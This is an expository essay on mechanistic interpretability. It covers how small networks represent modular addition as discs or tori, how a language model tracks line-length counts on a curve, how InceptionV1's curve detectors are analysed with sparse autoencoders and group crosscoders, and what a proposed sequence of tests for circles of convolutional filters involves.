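Researchers have a few times used the shape of a whole population to answer a question about how a network computes. The clearest case is a study of small networks that learn to add whole numbers, where two explanations predicted different shapes. The points in that study are responses rather than weights, and earlier work had already found a formula for each neuron.

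### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition is a convenient test case because small networks can learn it perfectly and researchers can check every possible input. The networks discussed here add on a clock with n = 59 hours, so there are 59² = 3,481 pairs (a, b) to add.

The network first turns each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition consistently find that training arranges the embeddings in a circle. In suitable coordinates, the number a lies at

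(cos θ_a, sin θ_a), with θ_a = 2πfa/n

Here the frequency f is the whole number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle before it returns to its start. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

The circle does not determine how the network adds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that both start from it. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

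cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

The pizza algorithm only averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · ( cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum by identifying that line. This fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One pizza network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

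Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of a small transformer, a network that combines its inputs through a step called attention. In the version with fixed, uniform attention, the output for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. After they reduced this network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, against 75% for the clock formula. In the version with learned attention, the output depended much less on the difference, which they took as a sign of the clock algorithm. They concluded that a small change in design can change which algorithm a network learns. This counts against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits.

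### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, re-examined these networks by studying neurons in groups. They put each neuron's pre-ReLU values for all 3,481 input pairs in a 59 × 59 table and used a Fourier transform to split the table into waves. They grouped the neurons by the frequency of their strongest wave. For each group, they treated each input pair as a point whose coordinates were the values of that group's neurons.

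The formula for these neurons came from McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They found that nearly every neuron in the first layer after the embedding (and attention, if any) is close to

N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's two phases. When they replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted formulas of this kind, the networks usually kept their accuracy.

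The phases determine the shape. If a neuron's two phases are equal, and φ is their common value, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every neuron in the group then computes a weighted sum of the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's midpoint, so the points fill a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, each neuron computes a weighted sum of four numbers, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, and the points form a torus with one circle for a and another for b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities if the neurons follow the formula exactly and the variation in their phases meets some conditions.

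| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (pizza) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle (clock) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The formula itself rules out the clock algorithm at this stage. The clock needs products such as cos θ_a cos θ_b, while the formula adds a term that depends only on a to one that depends only on b. The shape then helps distinguish the two remaining possibilities.

In both transformers, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's responses, and the points formed a disc. If the neurons' two phases differed by 11° in either direction, about 1% of the variation would already lie outside this plane, so each neuron's two phases must match closely. Zhong and colleagues had trained and published the "clock" network themselves. A third design, which adds the two embeddings, also gave a disc. A fourth, which receives the embeddings side by side,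 gave a torus, so the method can detect a shape other than a disc.

Barcodes from 100 training runs of each design mostly agreed. They also showed the discs and tori turning into circles in later layers, as expected if the network has computed the sum. Some barcodes still indicated a disc at the output, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the points formed a ring whose hole was too small for persistent homology to detect.

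### How much the shape settled

The results show that both transformers begin with the same kind of disc, so the supposed clock network does not have a separate clock circuit in this layer. The two networks may still differ in how they compute.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks and compared which input pairs the neurons responded to most strongly. On a scale where identical distributions score zero, the two transformers were 0.034 apart from each other and 0.20 and 0.17 from the side-by-side design. The difference between the transformers is small but statistically significant.

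The gap between the transformers is much larger on gradient symmetricity, a score from the original clock and pizza study that measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way. The transformers were 0.78 apart on this score, more than half their distance from the side-by-side design. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that the two are very close on every measure. The researchers also found that some neurons in the learned-attention network include an extra term that depends on the sum a + b, as the clock algorithm requires, so this network may combine the pizza algorithm with a weak form of the clock algorithm.

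The shape was informative because the two explanations predicted different shapes. Each point also had a known pair (a, b), so the researchers could colour the points by a + b and see what a point's position in the disc represented. Grouping neurons by frequency kept them from mixing separate circuits, and the replacement test linked the formula to the network's behaviour.

The circle of embeddings settled much less, because both algorithms use it. A circle of filters is equally limited as evidence unless competing explanations of the layer predict different shapes.

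### A curve of counts in a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) connected a shape to a mechanism in a much larger network, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare that number with the width of earlier lines, and compute whether the next word will fit.

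The researchers averaged the model's internal responses for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions contain 95% of their variation. To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers removed those directions from the responses. Removing them had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next item was a line break. Replacing the average response for one count with the average for another also changed whether the model started a new line.

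The model represents the count and the line width on similar curves, and its weights show how it compares them. Certain attention heads, which look up information from earlier in the text, rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore respond strongly when the line is nearly full. The rotation raises the highest similarity between the two sets of positions from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A head chosen at random from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

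The researchers first traced which features influenced one prediction, then noticed families of features for different counts, and only then looked for a curve. They had made little progress in an earlier attempt without this tracing because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. A shape may therefore be easier to interpret once we know which parts of the circuit it connects.

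### Sorting the curve features of InceptionV1

In image networks, the closest parallel is the work on curve features in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used a sparse autoencoder to fill some of the gaps between the ten curve detectors. The autoencoder also split the response of a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations into a left curve, a right curve and a remaining double curve. As the researcher, Liv Gorton, strengthened the penalty that keeps few features active at once, the double curve weakened and the two single curves grew stronger. This suggests that the unit contributes to two separate features. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic survey.

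However, the number of curve features may not match the number of distinct parts in the network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle. Their error could keep falling until they used dozens of features, each covering a smaller arc. A feature for a missing orientation therefore shows that the layer carries information about that orientation, but the feature need not be a distinct part of the network.

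*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) then sorted the features of layer 3b by how they behave under rotation and reflection. A group crosscoder takes the layer's responses to an image and learns to predict the layer's responses to 32 versions of that image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of output weights, one for each version. Rotating a feature by 22.5° shifts its blocks by one place.

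This gives a simple way to recognise rotated or mirrored copies. For two features with block lists d_i and d_j, the similarity is

S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g · d_j)

where g runs over the 32 transformations and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. When Gorton plotted the features by this similarity, they formed clusters that mostly matched the families that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand. Comparing the blocks within a single feature reveals its own symmetry. A line feature's blocks match again after eight steps, or 180°, while a curve's match only after a full turn.

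Group crosscoders could therefore provide the list of rotated copies needed to test the weight-symmetry rule directly. They do not test the rule, because they use only responses. The method can find only the symmetries that the researcher builds in, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye.

Fel and colleagues later recovered all the curve orientations in one block of directions and compared their result with a null model. They kept the part of the response that varies once per turn and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. In this artificial response, the waves that repeat two and three times per turn each accounted for about 0.04% of the variation, compared with 18% and 12% in the real response. The extra waves are therefore not a product of the analysis. The barcodes of filters lack this kind of control, but it tests only the shape of the responses, not how later units use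 them.

### Mapper graphs of language-model features

Mapper graphs of language-model features show how much one can learn without testing a mechanism. To build such graphs, researchers took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-2-small, an early language model, and joined groups that tend to be active on the same pieces of text. One chain of nodes runs from phrases such as "attributed to", through words such as "connect" and "belong", to phrases such as "in conjunction with".

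These graphs make thousands of features easier to browse, but neighbouring features need not influence one another or contribute to the same computation. A later graph compared the features' weights instead, and it grouped together many features that respond to the previous word or word fragment. One possible mechanism is that a single attention head produces or uses them all, but the graph's maker had not checked this.

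*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also groups features by how they activate together, but uses a different statistical method. The method recovered known families, such as features for colours and temperature, without being given their members in advance. It also found an unexpected family related to uncertainty in scientific writing. The paper treats such discoveries as hypotheses for further study, and it is reasonable to use Mapper graphs to generate hypotheses too.

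### From a loop of filters to a mechanism

These cases suggest a sequence of tests for a circle of convolutional filters.

The first is to give every filter an angle. For the primary circle, if a filter contains the x gradient in amount g_x and the y gradient in amount g_y, its angle is the direction of the point (g_x, g_y). For an unfamiliar loop, topologists can use circular coordinates, which turn a loop in a barcode into an angle for each point. On the ring of twelve points, for example, one can assign one full turn to a single edge and zero to the others. Spreading the turn as evenly as possible then gives each edge 1/12 of a turn, so the points receive angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on. The starting point and direction are arbitrary, and one still has to look at the filters to find out what the angle means.

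The next step is to restore each filter's original strength and its labels (the input channel it reads and the unit it feeds). This is harder when a feature is spread over several units. Even the most specialised feature Gorton found in layer 3b had only about 80% of its positive weight in one of the layer's parallel branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features spread across layers.

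One can then check whether the weights depend on differences between angles. Let α_i be the preferred orientation of input unit i, β_j that of output unit j, and θ_ji the angle of the filter between them. If the weights rotate with the features, then

θ_ji − β_j depends only on β_j − α_i

and so does the filter's strength. For example, suppose that the filter from an input unit at 0° to an output unit at 90° has an angle of 30°. The filter from the input unit at 90° to the output unit at 180° should then have an angle of 120°. To see whether the agreement is better than chance, one can randomly reassign the filters to different pairs of units and repeat the calculation. Any loss of agreement must then come from the connections.

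One can then rotate images to test whether the units respond in the order their angles predict. In deeper layers, this test has to come before the test of the weights, because finding α_i and β_j requires the responses.

The last step is to intervene. Removing the units for one orientation should mainly affect later units and decisions that depend on that orientation, and removing an equal number of other units provides a control. A more specific test is a swap, which shifts the responses of a whole family by one orientation step and rotates each unit's grid of responses by the angle of that step, without changing the image. If later units rely on this family for orientation, they should respond as though the image had turned.

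| Test | What a failure could mean | Work so far on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Give each filter an angle | The loop does not run through orientations, or too few filters lie near it | Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson identified orientations from averaged patches |
| Restore channels and strengths | The circle consists of weak or scattered filters that do not determine what any unit detects | Olah and colleagues studied labelled connections, but did not start from a loop |
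| Compare weights with angle differences | Units at different orientations work differently, or the researcher has matched them wrongly | Olah and colleagues checked selected families by eye |
| Rotate images | The angle describes changes in some other feature, not orientation in the image | Cammarata and colleagues tested the ten curve detectors |
| Remove or swap units | The network does not use the family for this purpose, or other units compensate | Olah reported removing a unit for right-facing animal heads, which tests a mirrored pair rather than a rotated family |

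The studies in the table use different networks, so they do not take any one circle through the whole sequence. VGG16 would be a convenient network for doing so, because its second layer has a published Mapper graph with a primary circle. Its first layer reads pixels directly, so one can calculate the orientations of the input units from their weights. It also has no 1 × 1 convolutions between these layers to recombine the filters.
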